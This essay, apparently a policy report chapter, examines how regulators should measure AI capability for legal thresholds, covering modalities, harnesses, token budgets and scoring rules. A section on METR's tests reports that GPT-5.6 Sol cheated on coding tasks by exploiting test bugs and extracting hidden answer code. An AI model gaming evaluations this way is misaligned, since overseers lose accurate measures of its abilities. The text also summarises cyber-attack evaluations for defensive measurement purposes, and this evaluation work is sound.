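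The fairest way to compare speech with text is to give one model the same questions in both forms. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested four models this way, and all of them did worse with speech. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), however, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 from recordings and 0.589 from exact transcripts on one group of reasoning tasks, while GPT-4o scored 0.555 and 0.589. A model can therefore do about as well with speech as with text on at least some tasks.

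Models can also score higher with speech than with text. On a set of 2,420 reasoning questions in which the sound itself carries clues, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with audio than with text alone, although part of that gap came from how it formatted its answers.

### What a converted test leaves out

Most of these spoken tests started as written ones. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on its first model to take in and produce speech directly, describes the basic method. OpenAI converted the written questions to speech with its text-to-speech program, Voice Engine, played the recordings to GPT-4o and, in nearly all cases, scored only the words of the answers.

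Converting written test questions to speech is cheap and lets a tester reuse existing questions and answer keys. But OpenAI warned that text with many symbols or a special layout doesn't convert well to speech, so it skipped or rewrote such questions. A wrong answer could also result from an error in the generated speech.

Lin and colleagues converted written questions to speech more carefully. They started with about 22,000 questions and removed those that needed a diagram, were hard to pronounce or gave the listener too much to remember. They then spelled out numbers and symbols, so that "2024" became "twenty twenty-four". In one of the five subjects, the model still received a long document as text and heard only the question. A regulator can't copy a threshold from the original text benchmark, because the spoken version contains a different selection of questions. The regulator would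 also have to give models the selected questions in writing.

A transcript of a synthetic voice reading an exam question loses almost nothing, so a system that transcribed everything first could get full marks without detecting tone. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) points out that such a system discards everything except the words before it makes any decision. If a caller says "yes, cancel it" in a doubtful voice, the system has no record of the doubt when it decides whether to cancel.

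Models that process sound directly can use such cues, but don't always. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compares seven real-time voice systems with related models that don't run live. The live systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate at recognising cues in the speaker's voice. Gemini 3.8 Live was 21 points behind Gemini 3.8 Flash.

People also correct themselves as they speak ("Tuesday, no, Wednesday"), but scripts read aloud rarely include such corrections. On requests that contain them, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* reports a score of 0.588 for GPT-Realtime and 0.176 for a system built on GPT-4o that transcribes the speech first.

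Ray and colleagues measured the effects of accents, noise and interruptions separately on 114 retail tasks:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech, American accent | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| With other accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| With background noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| With interruptions and asides | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| All of these | 30 | 45 | 39 |

With a speech threshold of 40, all three agents pass on clear American speech. Only xAI's fails when the callers have other accents, and only OpenAI's passes when all the conditions are combined. The callers were synthetic voices, so Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative. Two people also reviewed 91 failed calls and traced 14 to mistakes by the simulated caller and the rest to the agent. Even so, a speech threshold needs to specify which voices the test uses.

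### A dangerous skill that partly depends on pictures

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. This knowledge could help legitimate researchers, but also someone trying to make a biological weapon. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions require images. Beam's developers tested their model only on the other 107 and warned that the result doesn't represent performance on the whole test. Human experts scored 21.1 per cent on those 107 questions.

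Suppose a text-only model answers half of the 107 questions correctly. If the regulator marks the 172 image questions as wrong, the model's overall score is 19 per cent. It then appears slightly worse than the experts, although it did more than twice as well as they did on the questions it could attempt.

Leaving out the image questions avoids that mistake but ignores most of the test. A model that can explain what went wrong in an experiment from a photograph may be more useful to an amateur than a text-only model, because the amateur might not know which details to describe. A skilled user could describe the photograph to a text-only model. The regulator should consider the text and image scores separately, so that a low image score doesn't cancel out a high text score.

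### Four rules for one model

Suppose a model scores 80 on a text test, 62 on an image test and 45 on a speech test. A regulator can apply one threshold of 60 to all three, or separate thresholds of 75 for text, 65 for images and 40 for speech.

| Rule | Comparison | Is the model highly capable? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the best modality | 80 against 60 | Yes |
| Require every modality | 45 against 60 | No |
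| Take the average | 62.3 against 60 | Yes |
| Set separate thresholds | 80 against 75; 62 against 65; 45 against 40 | In text and speech, but not in images |

Burden and colleagues support the first rule in their proposal for the EU's entry test. They argue that a model can demonstrate an ability such as reasoning through either writing or speech, so competence in one modality is enough to show that ability. The rule includes too many models. It would count our model as highly capable even in a voice product, where it may be mediocre. It also gives a model more chances to cross the threshold by luck. If a model's true level is 58 on all three tests and each score has a typical random error of 2 points, the model has a 16 per cent chance of reaching 60 on any given test but about a 40 per cent chance on at least one.

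Requiring a model to meet the threshold in every modality has the opposite fault, which a developer could easily exploit. Before our model had a speech function, its scores were 80 and 62, so it was covered. Adding a poor speech function takes it out of the class, although it can still do everything it could do before.

A developer can manipulate an average in the same way. Adding a video function that scores 45 lowers the average from 62.3 to 58. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same on every test. Burden and colleagues reject simple averages of benchmark accuracy, partly because tests differ in difficulty and in how much a model can score by guessing. If our image test has four options per question and answers on the other two tests can't be guessed, correcting for guessing lowers the image score from 62 to (62 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 49 per cent. The average then falls to 58,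 and the model is no longer covered.

Separate thresholds, which Annex XIII of the AI Act envisages, reverse two of the results. The image score of 62 now fails and the speech score of 45 now passes. That makes sense if the best image models score about 80 and the best speech models about 50. But in a field where every model is weak, a low threshold can give the label to a model that would be ordinary by the standards of other fields. The regulator also has to combine the results into one verdict, and Annex XIII doesn't specify how. Our model is covered if passing one threshold is enough, but not if it has to pass all three.

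The most defensible rule for a threshold about general capability is to count a model's best modality, because a company can often work around a weakness in another one. LiveAnswer did this by putting a transcription program in front of GPT-5. If someone did the same with our model, its text score of 80 would predict its performance on many spoken questions better than its speech score of 45. The regulator should also test text and pictures together where a task offers both. GPT-5 answered almost every graph question in SEAM correctly when given both, but missed 21 per cent when given only text.

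Separate thresholds are more useful for harms that depend on a particular modality, such as imitating someone's voice in a phone scam. A transcription program can't imitate a voice, and a high text score is little evidence of whether a model can.

### Models that only make images or video

All four rules require a test with right and wrong answers. A model that only generates images or video usually can't be scored this way, because many different outputs would satisfy a request for "a harbour at dawn".

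One common automatic measure, the Fréchet distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A separate neural network converts every image into a list of numbers, so that each set becomes a cloud of points. If the clouds have averages μ₁ and μ₂, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe their spread, the distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the centres are, and the second measures how much the clouds differ in size and shape. Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of a table. A lower score means that the generated images, as a group, are more like the real ones, and testers can compare video clips in a similar way. The score doesn't measure how well each image matches its request, so testers estimate that with another model, trained on captioned pictures.

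The other approach is to ask people to choose the better of two results for the same request. A formula turns many such choices into a rating. On the Elo scale, which chess also uses, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their comparisons.

Neither approach gives "highly capable" the meaning it has for text. If two models each draw a beautiful diagram of the heart with the valves in the wrong places, people will prefer one of them, and its rating will rise. Ratings can identify the leading image generators, which might be enough for a relative threshold among them, but can't show whether the best one is as capable as a leading language model.

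Recital 99 of the AI Act, which Burden and colleagues quote, nevertheless calls large generative models a typical example of general-purpose AI because they allow "flexible generation of content", including images and video. The large models that the European Commission leaves out do only narrow tasks within a modality, such as sharpening images, while a generator that makes almost any video on request is harder to call narrow.

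If a video generator crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold, its developer could argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities because it can't write a program or solve an equation. The argument would be strong if the Commission compared the generator with the best language models, but weak if the comparison were with other video generators, as a separate threshold for each modality would imply. The Commission hasn't said which comparison it would use.

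Burden and colleagues accept that some kinds of output are too limited to demonstrate any ability, such as that of a model that can output only a single bit. An image can show much more, such as a worked sum or a labelled map. A regulator could therefore run SEAM in reverse, giving an image generator a SMILES string and asking it to draw the molecule, or describing a chess position in writing and asking for the board. A checker could mark the result right or wrong regardless of how attractive it is. For video, the regulator could ask the model to show the moves of a written chess game in the correct order.

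Such a test would measure whether a generator can follow exact instructions and get facts right. It would not measure the ability to make convincing fake footage of a real event, which might matter more to a regulator concerned about manipulation. To set a threshold for that ability, the regulator would need to measure how often viewers mistake the footage for real.

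## Fixing the test conditions: prompts, reasoning budget, tools and software around the model

After a regulator chooses the tasks and modality, testers still have to decide how to run the model. In the invented timetable test, changing the prompt moved the score by 22 points. A recent test of a real model produced an even larger difference.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to find out by trial what each control does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, released its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day the model launched. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, on the same games.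 The table shows the score at each level of reasoning effort and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
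| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from earlier turns. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to supply any earlier information the model needs. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One preserves the model's private reasoning (the working it produces before it acts) between requests. The other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using information from earlier in it.

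Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why these features matter. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent, so OpenAI's researchers examined its games. They found that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

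A memory fault like this is easy to mistake for low ability, because a weak model would also spend a long time on every move and make little progress, as Sol did. A tester can tell the two apart by checking the logs to see which earlier messages the model still had when it chose each move.

ARC Prize's results also show that the conditions interact. Raising the reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the Provider Adapter. The two headline scores came from different effort settings, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. When effort was held constant, the two harnesses' scores differed by 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort.

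Surprisingly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. This is a guess, but a model with its private reasoning switched off may reason more in its notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The interface provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now labels and publishes both results.

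At the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits its own coverage did. But Sol was tested with the Standard harness and Astra with a different one. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap falls from 92 points to 55. This is still a very large improvement, though ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

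The Standard harness is the same for every model, but it handicaps OpenAI's models because it discards their reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to keep that reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT, so customers rarely experience this handicap. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

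François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded that testers may use general settings available to all of a company's customers, but not a harness that is built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The distinction also matters for Claude Opus 5. It had scored 30.2 per cent, but TNW reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. How much that result shows about Claude depends on how much knowledge of these particular games Nvidia's engineers built into the harness.

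The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't settle which of Astra's two scores would count. If the Commission took 99.9 per cent as the record and tested other models with the Standard harness, no model would match it, and Astra itself would fall 37 points short under that harness.

### Prompts, examples and randomness

A language model continues the text it receives, so the prompt affects the form of an answer as well as its content. Testers often put solved examples in the prompt to show the model what kind of answer they expect. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro came from elaborate setups, such as putting 32 examples in the prompt and taking the best of eight answers. They expected the benchmark to still distinguish between models under simpler conditions. Whether a benchmark looks saturated can therefore depend on the prompt.

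Including answer options with a question can change a model's score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scored 90 per cent on a test of social bias with answer options and 99 per cent on the same questions without them. This test measures safety rather than capability. The direction of such effects varied between benchmarks, so a regulator can't correct for them by adding a fixed number of points. Agent software can also alter a question's format before it reaches the model, so a tester may change this condition unintentionally.

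Temperature, a setting for randomness, is another test condition to fix. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 does not change the model's probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 84 and 16 per cent, and near 0 the model almost always picks the first. Low temperatures therefore make a run easier to repeat.

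Faults in this part of a test usually show up as right answers marked wrong. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, checked a set of surprisingly poor runs and found that the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It then rescored those runs (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). To catch less obvious problems, Burden and colleagues recommend repeating the test with paraphrased questions and small changes of format. If the score changes a lot, it depends on the wording or format as well as the model's ability.

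### Reasoning effort and the token limit

The reasoning effort setting influences how much a model works before it answers, and the software cuts the model off when it reaches its token limit. If testers raise the reasoning effort without also raising the token limit, the model may reach the limit while it is still working, as DeepSeek-R1 did in Hobbhahn and colleagues' study. The usual signs are empty answers and answers that stop mid-sentence.

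The limit matters even more for agents, which use tokens to carry out each step of a task as well as to plan and check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents with budgets from low to very high. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber-security problems were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. AISI had already recommended large budgets for judging recent models after earlier work with the security firm Irregular, described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

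A low fixed limit on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, because an agent tends to need more tokens the longer a task takes a skilled person. Those long tasks are often the ones that matter most to a safety regulator. AISI roughly estimates, in work it hasn't yet published in full, that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In one simulated network attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

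AISI summarises results on its cyber suite with an 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model has an 80 per cent chance of success. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI had earlier given the length of the suite's longest task as 12 hours, but the horizon clearly increased. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper, which shortens the apparent doubling time by more than a third.

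Extra tokens help on some benchmarks more than others. On public software-engineering benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes.

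METR checks whether a token limit is too tight by plotting an agent's score at every level of token use, counting runs that haven't finished by that point as failures. A curve that flattens well before the limit suggests that the agent had enough tokens. A sudden rise at the end suggests that it was running out and submitted whatever it had. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a limit of 8 million tokens, the curve hadn't clearly flattened. METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. A rising curve is therefore a good reason to test again, but it doesn't prove that the first score was too low.

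### Tools and agent software

Tools let a model hand over work that it would do slowly or unreliably alone. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together. It doesn't compare them with its human results because the people it tested had no such help.

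But more elaborate software doesn't always raise a score. METR normally uses two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds an adviser that suggests a strategy, several copies of the model that propose actions and several more that rate the proposals. Sceptics had wondered whether commercial products tuned to their makers' own models, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would do much better.

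METR compared the harnesses by resampling its results many times and counting how often each came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples for Opus 4.5, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent of the samples for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among other caveats, METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests leave the agent to work alone, and that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better in that harness.

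This seems hard to reconcile with the 36 points that Astra gained from a change of harness at max effort. One possible explanation is that a harness matters greatly when it leaves the model without something it needs, such as its own earlier reasoning, and much less otherwise. Two cases can't establish that as a rule, but they suggest that a regulator should focus more on removing handicaps than on finding the most sophisticated software.

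Tool faults are easier to see in a transcript than in a score. In one METR task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results, so it got no information from them. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. When a task plainly needs a tool, a transcript with no tool calls suggests that the model had no information about the tool or that the connection was broken.

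### Time and money

Time limits cause failures that have nothing to do with the model. METR had to change its software to retry requests to the model that timed out, because a slow connection could otherwise have counted as a failed task. Such failures leave error messages in the logs and tend to cluster at busy times rather than on hard questions.

Money often sets the other limits. Astra's cheapest run on ARC-AGI-3 cost 17 times the $1,000 or so that Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow for a benchmark. TNW reports that Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs between $500 and $2,500, before any discount for repeated input. One such attempt at each task in a 78-task suite would cost at least $39,000.

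A more expensive run doesn't necessarily mean that the tester tried harder. With the Standard harness, Astra's best score came from its cheapest run, while the run with reasoning turned off cost nearly twice as much and scored far worse. A model that understands a game probably needs fewer moves to finish it. If a regulator limited spending, a provider that chose a low effort setting to save money might reach the limit sooner and get a lower score.

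### Comparing models or finding the most a model can do

The purpose of a test determines how generous its conditions should be. A comparison needs the same conditions for every model, and they can be modest. If a plain harness lowers two models' scores by ten points each, their order stays the same. In a safety test, the same drop could hide a dangerous ability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues say they need relative differences between models, not maximal performance, so they don't require the best possible agent software. For their four question-and-answer benchmarks, they prescribe step-by-step reasoning, no examples in the prompt and temperature 1. MMLU-Pro needs one run, and the other three use the average of three runs. For the agent benchmarks, they suggest a command line, a Python interpreter and a tool for making targeted edits to code. Every developer should be able to provide these tools,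 and they aren't specific to one benchmark. The specifications can be conservative but shouldn't fall too far behind current practice.

This is a sensible choice for a relative threshold such as the EU's. But the procedure doesn't set a reasoning effort or a token limit, the conditions that ruined R1's result in the same study, and it doesn't mention memory. Two providers could follow it with different settings and get results as far apart as Astra's. Burden and colleagues would close part of the gap by fixing the computing environment, sampling settings and prompt format, and by specifying in advance the same set of tools for all models.

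A ranking of models under one fixed set of test conditions can change under another. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 does better with the ReAct harness and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using a common harness could favour one of them. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token limit understates the leaders' advantage. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that testers comparing generations of models control the range of computation and report capability as a curve over that range.

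AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare results over time, but this meant the results understated what the models could do. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports the institute as saying that, without the limit, success rates would be so high that it couldn't calculate time horizons at all.

When testing for safety, AISI instead looks for the upper limit of a model's abilities. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and report negative results too. It also considers who the attacker might be, since an amateur and a well-funded group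 differ in skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can afford.

METR (2024) also recommended a safety margin above the measured result, because a developer may improve a model before the next round of tests, and anyone who steals the weights may improve it too. To learn how large the margin should be, METR ran experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

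Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes a common unit for such improvements, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. The range of 5 to 20 that Heim and Koessler cite, and that AISI repeated in 2025, comes from a 2023 survey by Davidson and others.

Newer measurements neither confirm nor refute that range because they use different units, but they vary too much for one multiplier to cover. Replacing METR's harnesses with commercial ones produced no measurable gain, while a twentyfold increase in tokens lengthened the cyber horizon AISI measured about sevenfold. Developers now train models to use some methods that were separate additions in 2023, such as step-by-step reasoning. A regulator that applied the old range to a current reasoning model could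 count the same improvement twice.

### A maximum with limits

Providers can object that nobody can measure the most a model can do. There is always another prompt to try, a better tool or a larger budget, and a legal duty can't depend on a search that never ends. The objection is right about an unlimited maximum. A regulator can avoid it by asking for the best result within a stated budget B and a stated set of tools T:

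M(B, T) = the highest score of any setup tried that costs no more than B and uses only tools in T

A larger budget or a longer list of tools can raise M but can't lower it, since every setup that was allowed before is still allowed. If a model crosses a threshold at a small budget, it also crosses it at every larger one. But a score below the threshold shows only that none of the setups tried was good enough, so the provider should report a score of 47, for example, as "at least 47".

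Heron, the invented model from the discussion of different kinds of threshold, scored 63 on a test of cyber-attack skills, where 55 was the level at which it could seriously help an amateur. Suppose that testers got the 63 with a large budget, that tokens cost $20 per million, and that the full results look like this:

| Tokens per task | Cost per task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20 | 39 |
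| 2.5 million | $50 | 47 |
| 10 million | $200 | 57 |
| 50 million | $1,000 | 63 |
| 100 million | $2,000 | 63 |

A regulator that tested Heron only at 2.5 million tokens would conclude that it was below the dangerous level, but an amateur with $200 to spend on each task could take it above. The regulator should therefore base the test budget on the attacker it has in mind, and limit money rather than tokens, because tokens tend to get cheaper. If their price fell by three-quarters while Heron was still in use, $50 would buy 10 million of them, and an amateur who couldn't have reached 55 at launch could then do so. One way to apply METR's safety margin would be to test with the number of tokens that the attacker's money is likely to buy by the end of the model's useful life.

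In the last two rows, doubling the budget from 50 million to 100 million tokens did not improve the results, which gives the testers a reason to end a search that could otherwise go on indefinitely. AISI is trying to turn this into a standard by defining "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more computation no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

A flat curve doesn't always show a model's limit, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that a score may stop rising either because extra computation doesn't help or because the test setup prevents the model from using it. With a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move, GPT-5.6 Sol could have used up a much larger budget relearning the same games. Before testers accept 63 as Heron's limit, they should use a second harness that handles memory differently to rerun at least the tasks it failed.

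## Scoring: what counts as success and how certain the result is

Even with the prompt, token limit and harness fixed, the same runs can produce very different scores. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

### Time horizons and cheating

The hours are a 50 per cent time horizon, like AISI's 80 per cent one but for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the results:

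probability of success = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability, as in item response theory. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50 per cent. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs.

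METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness.

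| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the runs in which the model cheated removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about how long a task can be before the model stops succeeding.

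METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, though METR says this review didn't change any of its conclusions.

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks, solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. It scores 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent (8 out of 14) if the testers leave out the runs where it cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of the six tasks it cheated on honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. Leaving those tasks out assumes that they were about as hard for the model as the other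 14, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it gets stuck.

The regulator can't tell from these runs whether the model has crossed a threshold of 50. The testers should close the loopholes and repeat the six tasks. They should also check the instructions, because METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If the threshold concerns cyber-attacks, they should keep a separate record of the cheating, since finding and exploiting a bug in the test software is itself a form of hacking.

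### Successes that the software marks as failures

Scoring software can also make a model look worse than it is. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that had been scored as failures on five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all the runs the models disagreed on.

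One study found that 15.3 per cent of the checker verdicts it examined on agent runs were wrong (95 per cent interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 10.7 per cent of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its solution. In another 4.7 per cent, the task was impossible, for example because a website blocked the agent. In one rejected run on the benchmark WebArena, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations.

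If an agent scores 60 per cent and 10.7 per cent of its recorded failures were successes that the checker wrongly rejected, the corrected score is about 64 per cent. But a regulator can't add four points to every score, because the error rate varied between benchmarks. The audit also covered only failures, so it didn't measure how many recorded successes were wrong. It would be better for people to review a random sample of both successes and failures before the regulator relies on the score.

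### How reliably the model has to succeed

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Both figures come from the same curve. Putting them into the formula above gives β ≈ 0.41, so the model should complete about 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

A regulator's one-hour threshold would therefore include Opus 4.5 if the required success rate were 50 per cent, but not if it were 80 per cent. Burden and colleagues also use 50 per cent in their ability scores, following a long tradition in psychological testing. The midpoint is statistically convenient because test results usually determine the middle of a curve better than its ends, but it isn't a judgement about how reliable a model must be to matter.

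The right success rate to require depends on how much a failure would harm the user. A company that lets an agent pay invoices needs it to succeed nearly every time. Someone who wants to break into a network may accept a tool that usually fails, as long as failed attempts have little consequence for them. For that kind of threat, an 80 per cent requirement would exclude models that are already dangerous.

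### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

Testers also have to decide how to score a task that the model almost finishes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The scoring software checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

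*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests agent software on the benchmark, gives the two scoring rules. Binary accuracy counts only tasks on which the agent gets full marks, while partial accuracy averages the marks over all tasks. The results below are for three models that could take several actions at each step.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Average mark on unfinished tasks |
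|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For Opus 4.8, completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, so the remaining 79.4 per cent of tasks contribute the other 34.2 points.

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but well behind on completed tasks, so which model counts as more capable depends on the scoring rule. *OSWorld 2.0* argues for partial credit because binary scoring gives the same zero to an agent that makes no progress and one that misses a final check. But partial credit can also hide a limit on what the models can do. No plotted model completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes, yet partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

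In September 2026 OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, counting only tasks that work without internet access. This is not comparable with Opus 4.8's 20.6 per cent, which is not a partial score. It isn't strictly comparable with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8 per cent either, because Astra was tested on a different set of tasks and a later version of the benchmark. On the same set as Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 per cent, so Astra led its closest listed rival by 2.4 points.

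Counting completed tasks is the better measure for a threshold about replacing a worker, since a half-finished expenses claim is of little use. Partial progress matters more when a skilled person, such as a criminal who already knows how to avoid detection, can finish the job.

### Several attempts at the same attack

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI expects it to take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a significant improvement on such multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

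If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.3), its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. The model is therefore too unreliable for security staff to use as an automatic tool, but it is likely to succeed for an attacker who can try five times. In a real network, however, the attempts might not be independent, because a failed attack could alert the defenders.

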